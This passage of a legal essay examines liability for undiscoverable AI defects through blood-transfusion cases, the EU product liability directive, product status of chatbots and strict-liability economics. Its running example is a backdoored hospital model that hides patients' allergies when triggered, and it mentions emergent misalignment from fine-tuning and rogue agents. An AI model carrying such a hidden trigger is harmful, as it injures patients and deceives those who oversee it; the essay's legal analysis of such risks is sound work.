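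A few courts have used a hindsight test instead. The Illinois Supreme Court quoted a version suggested by the legal scholar John Wade, which assumes that the manufacturer knew about the product's dangerous condition and asks whether selling it would have been unreasonable. The developer of the backdoored model would lose under this test, because no reasonable developer would knowingly release hospital software that hid patients' allergies. But a developer might reasonably release a very useful model that it knew would fail once in a million uses. The test therefore makes developers pay for some undiscoverable defects, but not for every injury.

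### Infected blood

The closest parallel to a hidden backdoor is a virus in donated blood. For years, hospitals knew that some of their blood carried hepatitis but had no test to identify the infected units. Frances Cunningham contracted the disease after a transfusion at an Illinois hospital in 1960. Until then, according to *Liability for Serum Hepatitis in Blood Transfusions*, courts had uniformly rejected claims like hers.

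In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court let a patient who contracted hepatitis from transfused blood sue the hospital in strict liability. The hospital argued that the virus could not be detected, but the court held that this was "of absolutely no moment", because a defence based on impossibility would in effect restore the negligence standard. It compared the blood to clams that carry typhoid. A seller could find the bacteria only by examining every clam under a microscope, which would leave none to sell, but is still liable to a customer who eats an infected one.

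The hospital also relied on an official comment to section 402A that makes an exception for products that cannot be made entirely safe. The comment's example is the rabies vaccine, which can do serious harm but prevents a disease that always kills. The court thought the exception protected only products that are dangerous even when pure, and the blood given to Cunningham was impure. A similar distinction could apply to AI. A backdoor is an impurity, while an occasional false statement from a properly trained model is more like a vaccine's side effect.

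*Strict Product Liability* (Oldham, 1972) discusses the contrary view that blood was unavoidably unsafe, and that a hospital should escape liability if it and its supplier had selected donors carefully. Legislatures mostly agreed with the hospitals. About 25 states had already protected blood suppliers when the court ruled, and Illinois changed its own law for transfusions from July 1971. The court's reasoning strongly supports a plaintiff suing over a hidden backdoor, but the legislative response suggests that lawmakers may intervene if strict liability threatens something the public badly needs.

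An English court faced the same problem thirty years later. In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), Mr Justice Burton ruled on claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The claims depended on a 1985 European directive that makes producers liable if their products lack the safety people are entitled to expect. He held that the infected blood was defective because the public had never accepted the risk. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but they rarely told patients. Burton refused to consider whether the blood service could have avoided the risk.

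The blood service then relied on the directive's development-risk defence, which protects a producer that proves scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have enabled anyone to discover the defect. The patients argued that the defence covers only unknown dangers, while the blood service argued that it also covers a known danger that nobody can find in the particular item. Burton agreed with the patients, so the defence failed, as CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains.

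Germany's Federal Supreme Court had given him some support. A mineral-water bottle had exploded because of a hairline crack that seven inspections had missed, and the court held the producer liable because everyone knew that such bottles could explode. Other courts had accepted the defence. A court in Amsterdam did so for blood carrying HIV at a stage when tests could not practicably detect it. Australia's Federal Court did so for oysters carrying hepatitis A, under a statute with slightly different wording.

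The law firm CMS questioned Burton's refusal to consider whether the defect was avoidable, and English judges in later hip implant cases have also disagreed with him on that point. Their disagreement concerns what counts as a defect, not his reading of the defence. The government decided not to appeal, partly to spare the patients further uncertainty, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001).

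On Burton's reading, a developer could not use the defence for a backdoor today, even one that was mathematically impossible to detect, because the general danger has been public for years. A company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in early 2024 would have a much better case, since Betley and colleagues did not report emergent misalignment until 2025. After that, the defence would no longer be available for new models with the same problem.

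One paper may be enough to defeat the defence. Burton adopted the view of an adviser to the European Court that even an isolated scientific opinion makes a danger foreseeable if producers could realistically have come across it. The adviser thought that research published only in a local Chinese-language journal in Manchuria might not count. Burton suggested that the modern equivalent was unpublished research that a company keeps in its own laboratory. AI companies do a lot of unpublished research, so a danger that one developer has discovered may still count as undiscoverable for its competitors.

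The remaining difficulty is how broadly to describe the danger. The defence protects almost nobody if the known danger is that "AI models sometimes behave unexpectedly", and almost everybody if it is that a specific phrase makes a specific model leave out allergies. Burton's examples were hepatitis in blood and cracks in bottles, which suggests a description between these two, such as backdoors in language models.

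### Is a model a product?

An American plaintiff can bring a product liability claim only if the thing that caused the injury counts as a product. Courts have traditionally treated information and services differently, and a chatbot has features of both. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which also involved the claim against Google as a component supplier, Judge Anne Conway held in May 2025 that the Character A.I. app was a product for some purposes. Megan Garcia could sue over defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

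That distinction could exclude many undiscoverable defects, because they often appear in a model's output, whereas a defect such as a missing age check is easy to find. A plaintiff injured by a rare, dangerous answer would have to persuade the court that the defect was in the software that produced the words rather than in the words themselves. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, as Ramakrishnan reports.

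Rulings on whether other software is a product are mixed. In 2023, a federal judge in California hearing claims that social media had harmed young users asked whether each function of a platform was like a physical product. According to Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, the judge allowed some claims, including those over missing parental controls and screen-time limits. The same year, a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court decided that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. Ramakrishnan concludes that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software generally.

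More rulings should follow. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, calling ChatGPT a dangerous product. She also reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, the statute OpenAI invokes in *Raine*.

Sharkey thinks product liability suits AI well, even though developers keep updating their models. She draws on the regulation of medicines, where lawsuits have worked alongside FDA approval. In her view, lawsuits are especially useful while regulators still know little about a new danger, because injured people's claims produce evidence. Her example is fracking, whose risks to groundwater were very uncertain when the technique was new.

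A weakness of her approach is that product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan lists several ways a model could do harm without being sold or distributed. A thief might steal its weights, an outside tester with private access might misuse it, or the developer might use it within the company. Hugging Face could not easily bring a product claim over the July 2026 attack, since OpenAI was testing the models internally. A developer that publishes its weights with no commercial motive would probably also escape product liability. Negligence can apply in all these situations, so Ramakrishnan thinks product liability could supplement it but not replace it.

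He is open to strict liability for egregious behaviour because he regards such behaviour as strong evidence of negligence. That reasoning does not extend to a defect that nobody could have found.

Congress could settle whether a model is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. If it passed, courts would still have to decide whether an undiscoverable behaviour was a defect.

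Other senators have focused on misuse. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. If such a law required no proof of fault, it could cover capability-triggered misuse, which product liability handles badly.

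### The new European directive

The European Union has already decided that software is a product. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers AI systems, whether downloaded or used online, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also does not count information as a product, which could lead to the same argument about words and software as in *Garcia*.

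An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes both easier to prove. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the developer does not comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the person needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

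These rules go further than Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, which a developer could rebut with evidence of careful testing. The directive's presumption concerns whether the product was defective, so evidence of careful testing does not directly rebut it. The patient in the hospital example would have to show that the software obviously malfunctioned when it left out the allergies. The developer would then have to show that the software was not defective or rely on one of the directive's defences.

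The new directive keeps the development-risk defence but makes it harder for AI companies to use. A developer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable when it released the product and for as long as the product remained under its control. A company that runs a model on its own servers, or keeps updating it, may therefore lose the defence if a paper published after release reveals the defect. A company that has published its model's weights and no longer controls them could still rely on what scientists knew at the time of release.

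Countries can also remove the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, and Spain did so for food and medicines. The new directive lets countries keep such rules and remove the defence for other specific types of product, if doing so is proportionate and justified by the public interest. Two people injured by the same undiscoverable defect could therefore get different results in Finland and the Netherlands.

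National governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so a person injured in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely on it directly against a developer. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they might not be able to read an old statute as covering software that it plainly excludes.

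The directive also has limits that matter for the worst AI accidents. It compensates only people, not companies, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. If an AI agent destroyed a company's network, the company would have to sue under another law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, still applies the 1985 rules.

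### Should advanced AI count as an abnormally dangerous activity?

American law has another form of strict liability, which does not require a product. A company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for the damage it causes even if it took every precaution. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, this rule applies to an activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, as long as the activity is not in common usage.

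Weil wants courts to apply this rule to the development of the most advanced AI, because he thinks negligence law cannot cover behaviour that science cannot yet predict or prevent. The rule suits undiscoverable defects because the victim would not have to show that anyone could have found the defect. The victim would still have to show that the activity was very dangerous and that the injury was the kind that made it dangerous.

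Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability for everything a model does would be far too broad. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner becomes able to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would hold the developer liable just for offering good lessons. Strict liability might therefore have to be limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen, but he doubts that courts could draw this line sensibly. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify, but a model that only finds flaws in complicated code is a less clear case. He thinks a judge could decide only by comparing risks and benefits, which negligence law already does.

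He also points out that courts usually impose this kind of liability on the person who uses a dangerous thing rather than the company that sold it. Gun makers, for example, have generally escaped it. This is a good objection when a developer publishes its weights and someone else runs the model. It is weaker when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer is still carrying on the activity when the harm happens.

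The requirement that the activity be uncommon may be a bigger obstacle. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread quickly, and cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that Chinese open-source models would match his company's newest hacking abilities within 18 months. The Restatement's commentary treats the supply of electricity as common usage because power lines run through the whole community, even though few companies operate them. More than a billion people now use AI, so a court could easily treat it the same way, even if Weil's supporters reply that only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Internal experiments with unreleased models would be easier to classify as uncommon.

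### What if the developer could never pay?

Ramakrishnan also objects that a developer facing bankruptcy has more reason to take care under a negligence rule than under strict liability. He adds that a negligence rule gives the company's lawyers an argument for better testing.

In his more detailed example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster if it takes no precautions. It can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures, assuming the developer would lose all its assets in a disaster.

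| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Negligence improves matters if courts would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer would then pay $50 million to avoid liability rather than face the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. On these figures, neither rule leads the developer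 to choose the comprehensive programme.

The argument also depends on the size of the company. With the same costs and risks, a developer with more than $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive programme even under strict liability. Under a negligence rule that required that programme, the threshold would be $30 billion, so the two rules would lead to different choices only for developers in the fairly narrow range between those figures. The largest AI companies are worth far more than that. Bankruptcy becomes a serious problem for them only if the possible damage is much greater, perhaps in the trillions.

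Compulsory insurance, which Weil favours, would help if insurers covered the whole loss and charged less for safer models. The comprehensive programme would then be the cheapest, costing $400 million including expected harm, compared with just over $2 billion for the basic one. But insurers probably could not cover a $200 billion loss from a single event without government support.

### Different rules for different harms

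Some scholars would limit strict liability to the injuries it handles best. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries caused by AI use, regardless of fault. He thinks these companies can reduce the danger more cheaply than anyone else, and that consumers have little reason to avoid risky products because their health insurers do not charge them more for using AI. He also thinks the companies can insure against these injuries and include the cost in their prices.

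Logue proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, in which an agency would award fixed benefits. The patient who had an allergic reaction would not have to prove a defect, let alone a discoverable one. In exchange, she would lose her right to sue under state law, so she might receive less than a jury would have given her.

Logue would leave financial advice to ordinary negligence and the special duties of advisers rather than extend the scheme to it, because markets can fall for everyone at once and no insurer can easily cover that. But physical injuries can create the same problem for insurers. A faulty brake usually hurts people one accident at a time, whereas a backdoor is present in every copy of a model, and an attacker could trigger it in thousands of hospitals on the same day. Logue's case for insurance therefore works better for scattered accidents than for a defect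 that many products share.

Abraham and Sharkey favour a mixture of rules that includes negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation. They think lawyers have exaggerated the problem of opaque models, because a court can judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing why a model produced a particular output. They consider it harder to decide which rule should apply to which use. This is especially difficult for a foundation model, since the same hidden defect could lead to a patient's misdiagnosis in one use and the loss of someone's savings in another.

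Companies could also divide the risk by contract. Hyperdimensional describes an arrangement in which AI systems would negotiate terms for each commercial use. A florist would get more generous protection than a hospital because less can go wrong. Participating developers would be immune from tort claims. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would have no say in the terms and could not sue those developers. The proposal excludes catastrophic risks, for which it suggests collective insurance like the federally supported scheme for nuclear power.
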